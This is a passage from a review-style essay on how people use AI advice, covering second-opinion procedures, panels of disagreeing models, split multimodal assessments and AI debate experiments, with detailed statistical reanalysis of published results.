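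In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of 70 clinicians, the clinician and an AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis that marked where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it came second, against 75% with their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the clinicians' scores with AI. Because the comparison group had no AI, the trial can't show whether marking the disagreements helped more than a plain AI answer would have.

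Showing a doctor several possible answers from one model is perhaps the closest clinical equivalent of a dissenting prediction. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared physicians without AI advice to physicians who saw either a language model's standard answer or its list of competing diagnoses. The standard answer raised accuracy by an estimated 5.0 points (95% interval −1.8 to 11.8), and the list raised it by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0). Neither gain was significant, and the intervals are too wide to show whether the list did worse than the single answer. None of these clinical experiments showed doctors contradictory predictions from two separate models.

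### Using a second opinion without showing it

A second opinion can be used without showing it to the person who made the first decision. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice.

They tested the procedure by recombining decisions from 10 existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements in medicine, misinformation, online reviews and other areas. It was 4.45 points more accurate than giving people AI advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

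The procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, the opposite of the trade-off in the film-review experiments. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person reached the AI's correct answer 71% of the time.

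This is a reanalysis, and people might judge cases differently if they knew someone else would settle disagreements. The procedure also depends on the second person having some skill. When the AI's advice came with explanations, the procedure did worse than the advice in three of 16 comparisons, all from Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where people working alone barely beat chance.

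## Panels of models and advice split by data type

In the film-review experiments, people saw one second opinion at a time, without reasons. A panel shows several models' predictions, often with an explanation for each, so people can see how many models support each prediction. The majority's prediction serves as the reference prediction, and any model that contradicts it dissents. People can also see when the models agree, and agreement matters more than disagreement.

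### One, three or five models

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba tested how panel size affects accuracy. Of their 348 participants, 260 were in this comparison. The other 88 saw three models with human faces, names and a conversational tone, which made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. Each person worked on one of three tasks: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

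Everyone judged 50 cases, answering once before seeing any advice and again afterward. The models were decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of simple questions about the case. Tsuchiya and Baba trained many trees on 500 cases and kept 30 to 36 that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases, so every model was 70% accurate. A language model turned the three features that mattered most to each prediction into a short written explanation. A dissenting tree therefore came with a dissenting explanation, as in the hotel-review experiment.

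With three models instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task (p = 0.012), and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task (p = 0.002). Panel size had no significant effect on accuracy on the recidivism task (p = 0.104). Five models were not significantly better than one on any task, although the dating result was close to significance (p = 0.064).

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that panels of five offer no additional benefit, but each group had only 26 to 32 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of several points. Even with three models, people on the dating task were slightly less accurate than any one of the trees alone.

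### Was the majority simply more accurate?

A majority vote is often more accurate than a single model because some of the models' errors cancel out. People could therefore make more accurate decisions just by following the majority, even if they learned nothing about the case from seeing the dissent.

Suppose the models make their mistakes independently and each is right with probability p. The odds that the majority is right then depend only on its margin, the number of votes for the majority prediction minus the number against:

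odds that the majority is right = (p / (1 − p))^margin

For models that are each 70% accurate, this gives:

| Vote | Margin | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2–1 | 1 | 70% |
| 3–2 | 1 | 70% |
| 3–0 | 3 | 93% |
| 4–1 | 3 | 93% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 99% |

Across all cases, the majority would be right 78% of the time with three models and 84% with five. The trees in the experiment probably gained less, because they learned from the same 500 cases and are likely to have shared many errors. For three models with the same accuracy, independent or not, the exact gain is:

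majority accuracy − accuracy of one model = share of cases with a split vote × (2m − 1) / 3

The reported follow rates imply that three trees split on about 33% of the income cases and 46% of the dating cases. If m, the share of split votes in which the majority is right, was about 64%, the majority vote was more accurate than a single tree by the same amount that people's accuracy rose.

People's behaviour gives another estimate. On the income task, people with one model departed from its prediction on 14% of cases and were about as accurate as the model, so roughly half of their departures must have been from correct predictions. If people were equally good at choosing when to depart from a majority of three, that majority was about 73% accurate. The same calculation gives 74% for the dating task. A different calculation, based on how often people switched to correct and wrong advice, gives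 76% and 75%. (When applied to the single models, which were 70% accurate, it gives 69% and 72%.)

These rough estimates suggest that the majority was 3 to 6 points more accurate than one tree. People's accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points, so the better prediction could account for the whole gain. Tsuchiya and Baba report the majority's accuracy on unanimous and split votes beneath their charts, which allows a more direct check.

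They argue that people were not simply counting votes, because accuracy didn't keep rising as panels grew. But if the trees shared most of their errors, a majority of five may have been little better than a majority of three. An extra group that saw only the majority's prediction, with one explanation and no vote count, could show whether seeing the dissent helped. If that group were as accurate as people who saw all three models, the visible dissent would have added nothing.

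Larger panels also make the mere presence of dissent less informative. Three independent models with 70% accuracy would split on 63% of cases, five on 83% and seven on 92%. With seven, a split is more likely than a correct majority, which would occur in 87% of cases. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports an accuracy threshold of 80% for independent, equally accurate models, below which splits eventually become more common than correct majorities as the panel grows.

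When models differ in accuracy, their average accuracy is not enough to predict whether a correct majority is more likely than a split. In one example, half the models are 99.9% accurate and half are 55% accurate, for an average of about 77%, yet a correct majority remained more likely than a split at every panel size checked, up to 400. A designer should therefore calculate both probabilities from the individual accuracies, and from real predictions if the models share errors. A warning that "the models disagree" helps little if it appears on nearly every case, but the vote margin can still be informative.

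### What people did when the vote was split

The next table shows how often people switched to the model's prediction, or the majority's, after first giving a different answer.

| Advice | Income | Recidivism | Dating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One model | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three models, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three models, 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five models, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
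| Five models, 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five models, 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Unanimous panels persuaded people to switch 20 to 34 percentage points more often than a single model did. When one of five models dissented, people switched about as often as with a single model on the recidivism and dating tasks, and more often on the income task. The lone dissenter seems to have removed some or all of a unanimous panel's extra influence. When panels split almost evenly, people switched less often than with a single model.

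Tsuchiya and Baba call people's response to unanimous panels overreliance. On the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three models were wrong, compared with 60% when two of the three were wrong. But unanimous panels of five were highly accurate, so people had few chances to make this mistake. Tsuchiya and Baba acknowledge that this overreliance contributed to higher accuracy.

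On the recidivism task, a dissenting model also made people less likely to follow a correct majority, without measurably helping them resist a wrong one. People whose first answer was wrong switched to the correct answer 68% of the time when all five models gave it, but only 35% of the time when four of the five did. People whose first answer was correct kept it 58% of the time when all five models were wrong and 50% of the time when four were, a difference that was not significant.

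After seeing a 2–1 vote among three models, people were more accurate than in their first answers on all three tasks. Unanimous votes improved accuracy on recidivism and dating, but not on income, where people's first answers were already good in the cases the models agreed on. With five models, 4–1 votes improved accuracy on all three tasks, but 3–2 votes didn't improve it on any of them.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement with 3–2 votes to confusion and too much information. That is possible, and people became less confident after such votes on the income and recidivism tasks. But people switched to the majority in at most 30% of the cases where they had disagreed with it, so the advice could not change their accuracy much. The majority may also have been only slightly more accurate in these cases than the people it advised.

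Trees are also more likely to disagree on some kinds of cases than others, so differences between unanimous and split votes could partly reflect the cases themselves. On the income task, even before seeing any predictions, people were less confident about cases where the three models disagreed than about cases where they agreed (3.47 against 3.90 on a scale from 0 to 6). To isolate the effect of seeing disagreement, an experiment needs some people to judge the same cases without seeing it.

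### Splitting one model's advice

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, includes this comparison. Three automotive experts had determined whether each car's asking price was reasonable or too high.

The advice came from GPT-5.1, a language model that assessed each listing in three separate runs. The first run used the photographs and asking price, and the second used the technical specifications and asking price. The third used all the information and produced the overall advice, which served as the reference prediction. Whenever the photo-based and specification-based assessments disagreed, one of them contradicted the overall advice and served as a dissenting prediction.

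Mishra and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to each of four displays, which showed the overall advice either alone or with the two separate assessments, and either with or without written explanations. Each person judged eight cars on which the assessments agreed and eight on which they disagreed. The overall advice was right for six of the eight cars in each set, so people could not use agreement to tell whether the advice was correct.

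The table shows the four possible outcomes as percentages of all decisions.

| Display | Correct following | Harmful override | Harmful following | Correct override | Joint accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall advice | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1% |
| Overall advice with explanation | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9% |
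| Overall advice and separate assessments, all with explanations | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9% |

People were more accurate with the fullest display than with the plainest one, even though they overrode a smaller share of the wrong advice (35.4% instead of 43.8%). In every 100 decisions, they correctly followed the advice about seven more times and correctly overrode it two fewer times. They were still eight percentage points less accurate than if they had followed all of the advice.

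Mishra and colleagues had predicted that showing the separate assessments would improve accuracy. The estimated improvement was 2.2 points across the combined groups with and without explanations, but it was not significant (one-sided p = 0.074). The result is more encouraging on the narrower question of whether the display preserves accuracy, because the p-value from their analysis of individual scores implies a 95% interval of about −0.7 to +5.1 points. This would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin as small as 1 point, although the researchers hadn't set a margin and the interval doesn't account for the display's effect varying between cars.

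That result covers all the cars, but only half came with dissent. On those alone, accuracy rose by about half a point. With eight decisions per person, the 95% interval for this change is roughly −4 to +5 points, which is too wide to rule out a 3-point loss.

### Visible agreement and visible disagreement

The separate assessments changed people's decisions only when the two agreed. The next table combines people who saw explanations with those who didn't. The accuracy figures follow from the other two columns.

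| Photo-based and specification-based assessments | Separate assessments | Followed advice when right | Overrode advice when wrong | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agree | Hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Agree | Shown | 80.0% | 25.0% | 66.3% |
| Disagree | Hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| Disagree | Shown | 69.4% | 46.7% | 63.7% |

When people could see that the two assessments agreed, they followed correct advice 9.2 percentage points more often and wrong advice 12.5 points more often. They were more willing to follow advice but no better at telling whether it was correct. When people could see that the assessments disagreed, they behaved almost exactly like those who couldn't.

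Mishra and colleagues had instead expected the display to help most when the assessments disagreed. They describe the disagreement as visible but unused. But ignoring it was reasonable, because the overall advice was right on 75% of the disputed cars and the dissenting assessment on only 25%. If people had responded by following all advice less often, as Lu and colleagues' participants did with similarly inaccurate second opinions, they would have been less accurate.

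People had no way of knowing how reliable the dissent was, so this doesn't mean they judged it well. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what a disagreement implied about the overall advice. The photo-based price assessments also tended to be "reasonable", which could have made a disagreement seem less meaningful.

The explanations may not have helped because each separate one covered only one type of evidence. A photo-based explanation could mention visible wear but not mileage, and the researchers barred the overall explanation from using language that would reveal a conflict. No participant read an explanation of why the photos and specifications led to different conclusions.

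In the researchers' statistical model, explanations changed the effect of showing dissent very little. On disputed cars, showing the separate assessments multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.06 without explanations and 0.98 with them. When the assessments agreed, showing them multiplied the odds by 1.08 without explanations and 1.37 with them. The difference between these two patterns is not significant (p = 0.280), but the results don't support the idea that dissent becomes more useful when it is explained.

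Mishra and colleagues also cite Reingold and colleagues as finding that adding explanations to a simple disagreement signal could increase overreliance. The hotel-review experiment can't support that claim, because no participant saw a dissenting prediction without an explanation.

People may have treated the two agreeing assessments as independent confirmation, even though both came from the same language model, with the same knowledge and probably many of the same errors. Mishra and colleagues consider this kind of herding plausible but say that their experiment can't establish it. Several AI agents can also have more influence than one when there is no correct answer. In *The More, the Stronger?*, people who discussed paintings with five agents changed their opinions significantly more than people who discussed them with one.

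### Why the two experiments seem to disagree about dissent

Tsuchiya and Baba concluded that a dissenting model reduces the pressure to conform, but Mishra and colleagues found that visible disagreement had no effect. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared.

Tsuchiya and Baba compared split votes with unanimous ones, and people could see both. The same comparison in the used-car experiment also suggests that dissent has a large effect, but almost all of the difference arose because seeing the assessments agree made people follow more of the correct advice. People who saw the separate assessments followed 80.0% of the correct advice when the assessments agreed and 69.4% when they disagreed, a gap of about 11 points. People who couldn't see the assessments followed 68.8% of the correct advice on the disputed cars, nearly the same share as those who saw the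 disagreement.

The panel experiment has no group that judged the same split cases without seeing the votes, but its single-model group gives a rough baseline. Compared with that group, people switched to the panel's answer much more often when it was unanimous and somewhat less often when it was a 2–1 majority. Agreement therefore probably explains most of the difference between unanimous and split panels in this experiment too, although near-even splits among five models seem to have had a separate effect.

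In one experiment, unanimous trees were more likely to be right, so people had good reason to follow them more often. In the used-car experiment, agreement was unrelated to correctness, and people gained only because they followed the advice more often and it was right 75% of the time. Participants received no feedback that would have taught them that agreement was uninformative, and they may have learned elsewhere that agreement between sources is usually a good sign.

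If visible agreement makes people follow correct advice 9.2 percentage points more often and wrong advice 12.5 points more often, as the used-car rates suggest, it improves joint accuracy whenever the advice is right on more than about 58% of the undisputed cases. Most useful models easily exceed this threshold. However, people also catch fewer of the errors that both assessments share, which may be unacceptable if those errors are dangerous.

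### Measuring cases with and without dissent

When a display sometimes shows dissent, people can also see when the models agree. Seeing agreement can affect overall accuracy more than seeing dissent, because two accurate models agree on most cases. In the earlier example of two models that disagree on 10% of cases, the reference model is right about 89% of the time on the other 90%. If people responded to visible agreement as they did with the cars, accuracy on those cases would rise by almost 7 points, which would raise overall accuracy by about 6 points. A 5-point fall in accuracy on the disputed cases would lower overall accuracy by only half a point.

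This is only an illustration, since people who already follow most predictions have less room to follow more. The effect can also go the other way. Frequent contradiction may have made Lu and colleagues' participants distrust the model even when a peer agreed with it. In the used-car experiment, though, people saw disagreement on half of the cars and still trusted agreement.

An evaluator therefore needs to measure eight rates: how often people follow correct and wrong predictions, on disputed and undisputed cases, under the old and new displays.

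Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they disagree, to avoid the persuasive effect of agreement. This might work at first, but people who know the rule can infer agreement whenever the assessments aren't shown. This problem might not appear in a short experiment whose participants don't know the rule.

### What neither design can show

Neither experiment can show whether people would use disagreement well if it were a reliable warning. In the used-car experiment, disagreement carried no information about errors. In the panel experiment, split votes probably did, but Tsuchiya and Baba couldn't separate the effect of seeing them from differences between the cases. The used-car researchers also didn't record whether people looked at the separate assessments, so they can't distinguish people who considered a conflict and dismissed it from people who never noticed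 it.

The effect of explaining the dissenting prediction is also unclear. Every model in the panel experiment came with an explanation. The used-car experiment included separate assessments without explanations, but it added explanations to the overall advice and both assessments at once. A difference between those groups could therefore come from explaining the reference prediction rather than the dissent.

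The used-car experiment had no group working without advice and didn't ask people for an answer before showing them the advice. So it can't show how much any of the displays helped compared with no advice, or how often people would have matched the advice anyway. The panel experiment asked for first answers, and 64% were right on average across the three tasks, but asking may have changed how people used the advice.

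A follow-up could use three models and assign people to one of four displays: the majority's prediction with its explanation, the same with a vote count, the same with the dissenting explanation added, or one model's prediction with its explanation. Comparing the first display with the last would show how much people gain from a more accurate prediction. Adding the vote count would show how seeing the models agree or disagree affects decisions on the same cases, and adding the dissenting explanation would show whether seeing the reasons for dissent helps. The researchers could also tell half of the people in each group how often the majority is right when the models agree and when they split.

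## Arguments presented for both sides

Unlike a set of highlighted words, a written argument can quote evidence, explain why it matters and include a rebuttal of the other side. Since 2022, several research teams have tested whether people choose the right answer more often after reading arguments for two competing answers. Most of this work concerns *debate*, a method proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Two debaters argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides between them.

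In a debate, unlike the displays covered so far, the judge sees no reference prediction. One debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and the judge isn't told which is which. Overreliance and underreliance therefore don't apply, and joint accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge picks the right answer. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, and they assign that adviser the wrong answer half the time.

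### Debates about a text

The first results were negative. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported them in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument came with one to three short extracts from the text. Writers earned a bonus whenever a reader chose their answer, so those assigned a wrong answer had a reason to mislead. Then 194 crowd workers answered the questions, with 90 seconds to look at the text and any other material.

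The workers did better with the extracts than with the story alone, but the arguments did not help. Accuracy was highest among workers who saw the extracts without arguments. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments.

One possible reason is that neither argument included a rebuttal of the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments. They gave 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, up to five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. Without arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. Excluding abstentions, accuracy fell from about 81% to 78%. The difference was not statistically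 significant, but an experiment with 16 judges could easily have missed a real loss of that size.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions from the same collection but didn't let the judges read the story. Judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software highlighted to show they were genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. Most of the debaters were members of New York University's debate team.

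Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 sessions with a single human adviser (p = 0.04). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. The researchers added the single-adviser sessions only in June, about four months after they began collecting debates, so the comparison is less controlled than a randomized experiment.

When GPT-4 wrote the arguments, debate no longer had an advantage over a single adviser, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of single-adviser sessions. GPT-4 made poor use of the story, quoting an average of 127 characters of new text per round in debates, compared with 362 for the human debaters.

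Three months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) published *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, an experiment in which debates between language models did help judges. They again hid the story from the judges and verified the quotations. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with only the question and the two possible answers. People who can read the whole story get at least 89% of such questions right, so debate had little room to raise accuracy further.

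The judges were unusually capable, though. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. A moderator or clerk without that training might do worse.

### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19. People have firm opinions on this subject, whereas judges of a debate about an unfamiliar story start with none. The researchers asked 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, whether specific claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o wrote the arguments and cited sources the researchers had supplied. Judges could question the debaters over three rounds.

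| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, wrong about half the time | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Most of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71.1% with debate and 56.0% with an adviser. Sceptical judges reached 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with an adviser, not a significant difference. A later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports an advantage of 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

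The published transition rates show that debate's advantage came from protecting judges from being talked out of right answers. Mainstream judges who started out right kept their answer 87% of the time with debate and only 64% with an adviser. Those who started out wrong ended up right at about the same rate, 43% with debate and 42% with an adviser. Protecting right answers matters much more when the adviser is wrong half the time than when it is usually right.

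Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave judges no source text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair of statements concerned US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Judges chose a statement, read three short turns from each debater and chose again.

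Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The debate result is weaker than it looks because that group started below 50%. If the arguments had only confused people into answering at random, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, more than half of the reported gain. The percentages imply that the group had 92 people, and the 95% interval for their final accuracy, about 47% to 68%, includes 50%.

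Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it. Including their answers from before the discussion gives about 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The interval for the 59% is roughly 53% to 64%, so debate probably helped people find the right answer, though not by much. It is less certain whether debate helped more than an adviser, because the 9-point difference in final accuracy between the original debate group and the adviser group has an interval from about −6 to +24 points.

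### Explanations for and against a factual claim

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes fact-checking experiments in which 80 crowd workers judged whether claims were true. People relied too much on a language model when its explanation was wrong. The researchers then had the same model explain both why each claim could be true and why it could be false. Showing people both explanations reduced overreliance, but it did not make them significantly more accurate than showing them passages found by a search engine.

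The search results are a demanding comparison because people can read and judge them for themselves. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a task in which people checked facts in AI output. Showing people the AI's explanation, confidence and label led to overreliance, whereas showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Two-sided explanations may still be useful despite these results, but a designer who can show people the evidence should test that first.

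The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* gives some idea of how people divide their attention. Its 208 participants could open two evidence documents for each claim, alongside the AI's prediction. In early trials, people had to say whether the claim was true, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether participants would use the AI's prediction or do more research.

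One group saw an explanation of why the prediction was uncertain, which pointed out where the evidence agreed and where it conflicted. This is close to a two-sided explanation. Another group saw an ordinary explanation of the verdict.

| Explanation | Used correct predictions | Used wrong predictions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

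The differences between groups were not significant. Taken at face value, explaining the uncertainty instead of the verdict reduced the use of wrong predictions by 7.4 points and the use of correct ones by 4.7. At those rates, it would improve accuracy only if the model were right less than about 61% of the time. This comparison is rough because someone who decides to do more research has not yet given a wrong answer.

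Explanations also seem to have replaced some of the participants' own checking. Among participants given no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given explanations. Two long arguments might similarly make people less likely to consult a source that is available to them. An evaluator can test this by recording which documents people open.

### Contradictions within one answer

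A language model's explanation sometimes includes unintended dissent, when one part contradicts another. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained such inconsistencies. Listing sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones.

Readers can spot a contradiction without any outside knowledge, which is an advantage over highlighted words. Assigned dissent appears whether the model is right or wrong, but a contradiction is a useful warning if the model contradicts itself more often when it is wrong. If it does so equally often when it is right, people who notice will reject good answers as well. A team can estimate both rates by testing the model on questions with known answers and counting the contradictions in its right and wrong answers.

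This suggests an easier alternative to a dissenting model. A system could generate several answers to the same question and highlight where they conflict, without writing an opposing case when they agree. People would then see contrary arguments mostly where the model's answers vary. The method would miss errors that the model makes consistently, which are probably the hardest for people to catch.

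### Arguing back

Debate might help more if people could take part by raising objections with the model and reconsidering after it replies, but the evidence so far is not encouraging.

Khan and colleagues found that judges who only read a finished debate were as accurate as judges who could comment and ask questions after each round. This surprised them, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever seems doubtful. In an earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues, an extra round of counter-arguments made no measurable difference either.

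Carro and colleagues tested two kinds of discussion after the debate. In one, two to four people discussed it for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and accuracy barely changed (63.0% before, 62.2% after). In the other, one person deliberated with two language models, each assigned to one of the statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant. The judges had already read a full debate, so the models may have added little new information. A discussion that replaced the debate instead of following it might have a larger effect.

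Taking the majority of several people's independent answers seemed to work better than discussion. In a reanalysis by Carro and colleagues, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. The starting accuracy was again below 50%, and the final accuracy was about the same as the 63.0% that individuals in the discussion groups had reached after reading the debate.

A model can also generate arguments against the system's recommendation. In *Beyond Recommender*, this reduced overreliance but increased underreliance.

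### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller proposes replacing the recommendation with evidence for and against each option. This goes further than adding a second argument, because people have to weigh the evidence themselves instead of deciding whether to follow the recommendation. Le, Miller and colleagues reported higher accuracy, which supports the idea, as does the fact-checking result of Jain and colleagues.

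Debates are a harder test of the same idea. Like Miller's proposal, they leave out the recommendation, but they also hide the balance of the evidence, because each debater makes the best case it can. A system that followed Miller's proposal honestly would often show people more evidence for the right option, whereas in a debate they have to notice that one of two confident arguments is worse.

Leaving out the recommendation can waste a lot of information. Carro and colleagues asked five commercial language models the same questions, and considered all five weaker than the debater. Before reading any arguments, the models were right 85% to 93% of the time, while people who read a debate were right about 59% of the time.

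If people who are 48% accurate alone sometimes adopt the prediction of a model that is 85% accurate, and otherwise decide for themselves, the formula implies that they need to adopt it on just 28% of questions to reach 59%. People gave the reference model about that much weight in the hotel-review experiment when they saw one explanation. Nobody has tested a plain recommendation on these questions, but it would not have to persuade people very often to match the debate.

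The gap is smaller where the arguments contain good evidence. GPT-4-Turbo correctly answered 92.5% of questions from the collection used by Khan and colleagues when it could read the story, compared with 88% for people judging its debates. Asking the model directly would still have been slightly more accurate.

Debate researchers have a reason to ignore this. They want a method that works when nobody can tell whether the model is honest or correct, and its recommendation is of little use then. But a hospital or review site that has measured its model's accuracy on labelled cases would need some other reason to hide a prediction that is usually right, such as wanting staff to keep up their own skills.

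### Can people check the claims?

The next table compares the debate experiments. The last column gives accuracy in the comparison condition, followed by accuracy with arguments for both sides.

| Experiment | Who wrote the arguments | What judges could check | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Freelance writers | Extracts, and the story for 90 seconds | Same without arguments | No gain |
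| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Freelance writers | Extracts, and the story for five minutes | Same without arguments | 74.8% → 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Human debaters | Verified quotations | Single adviser | 74% → 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotations | Single adviser | 80% → 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotations | Single adviser | 78% → 88% |
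| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Citations | Single adviser | 60.0% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | Single adviser | 48.8% → 57.6% |

In the maze experiments, people made good use of an explanation they could easily check. The debates partly fit this pattern. Final accuracy was highest, at 84% and 88%, where judges could trust the quotations, lower with citations, and lowest where judges had only the debaters' claims. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence, because without it a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is true.

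But in the two experiments by Parrish and colleagues, where judges could check the most, the extracts improved accuracy and the arguments written around them did not. Those were also the only experiments in which the comparison group had the same evidence. The successful debates might therefore have worked because each side brought out evidence the other would have hidden, rather than because people learned from the reasoning.

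The mistakes that judges made with a single adviser support this reading. Michael and colleagues found that 52% of these mistakes involved a judge who never got the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. These advisers quoted slightly more of the story per round than debaters did, so the problem was which passages they quoted, not how much they quoted. An opponent fixes that by quoting the passage the adviser left out.

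No one has compared a full debate with a list of the same quotations from both sides, without the arguments. The result would matter to designers because the list is quicker to read than three rounds of debate and gives a skilled writer less room to mislead.

### Is the wrong side just as persuasive?

If the arguments for right and wrong answers were equally persuasive, judges who knew nothing else would be right half the time. The wrong side won 12% of the human-judged debates in Khan and colleagues' experiment, 16% of those with human debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment, 30% of those on the COVID-19 claims and 42% of those on the scientific statements. The tasks and judges differ too much to attribute this range to the arguments alone, but the correct side had some advantage in each case.

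Using language models as judges, Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and that this advantage grew as they became more skilled. Selecting the most persuasive arguments therefore made judges more accurate when an equally skilled opponent could reply. With a single adviser, it made judges less accurate, because it improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones.

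People argued for wrong answers more persuasively than GPT-4 did in 2023, and current models may also be better at it. Michael and colleagues found that judges with a single adviser arguing for the wrong answer were right 87% of the time when the adviser was GPT-4, but 60% when it was a person. Freelance writers hired by Parrish and colleagues also made good cases for wrong answers. The researchers rated the arguments for right answers higher on average, but the arguments for both sides averaged more than 7 out of 10.

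A dissenting explanation written against a correct prediction is an argument for a wrong answer. If people saw one in every case and decided only on the arguments, their accuracy would equal the share of debates that the correct side won, which was between 58% and 88% in these experiments. With a reference model that is 87% accurate, they would match its accuracy only at the top of that range. To do better, they would have to use the model's recommendation as well as the arguments.

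### An adviser who is wrong half the time

The choice of comparison explains much of debate's success. Debate is compared with an adviser who has no opponent and whom researchers assign to the wrong side half the time, so that the adviser's position gives judges no clue about the answer. This is a fair way to isolate the value of an opponent, but it poorly represents a model in use, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge when they call it a worst case.

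The published results make it possible to estimate what a better adviser would have achieved. Rahman and colleagues' counts show that judges were right 83.9% of the time when the adviser was right and 37.4% when the adviser was wrong. If people behaved the same with an adviser of accuracy a, then:

joint accuracy = a × 83.9% + (1 − a) × 37.4%

With an adviser who is right about 70% of the time, accuracy would equal debate's 70.1%. With one who is right 87% of the time, it would be 77.9%, almost 8 points higher.

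The same result follows from the break-even ratio. With the adviser, overreliance was 62.6% and underreliance was 16.1%. In debate, judges chose the wrong side 29.9% of the time. If the wrong side wins equally often whichever side the adviser would have taken, replacing the adviser with a debate prevents 32.7 points of overreliance and adds 13.8 points of underreliance. The ratio of added underreliance to prevented overreliance is 0.42, which is the break-even ratio for a model that is 70% accurate.

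Debate did better when Michael and colleagues used human debaters. With a human adviser instead, judges were right 60% of the time when the adviser was wrong and, judging from the average, about 88% of the time when the adviser was right. The adviser would have to be right about 86% of the time for these judges to be as accurate as those who saw debates. Based on the averages alone, the adviser in Khan and colleagues' experiment would have to be right at least 73% of the time.

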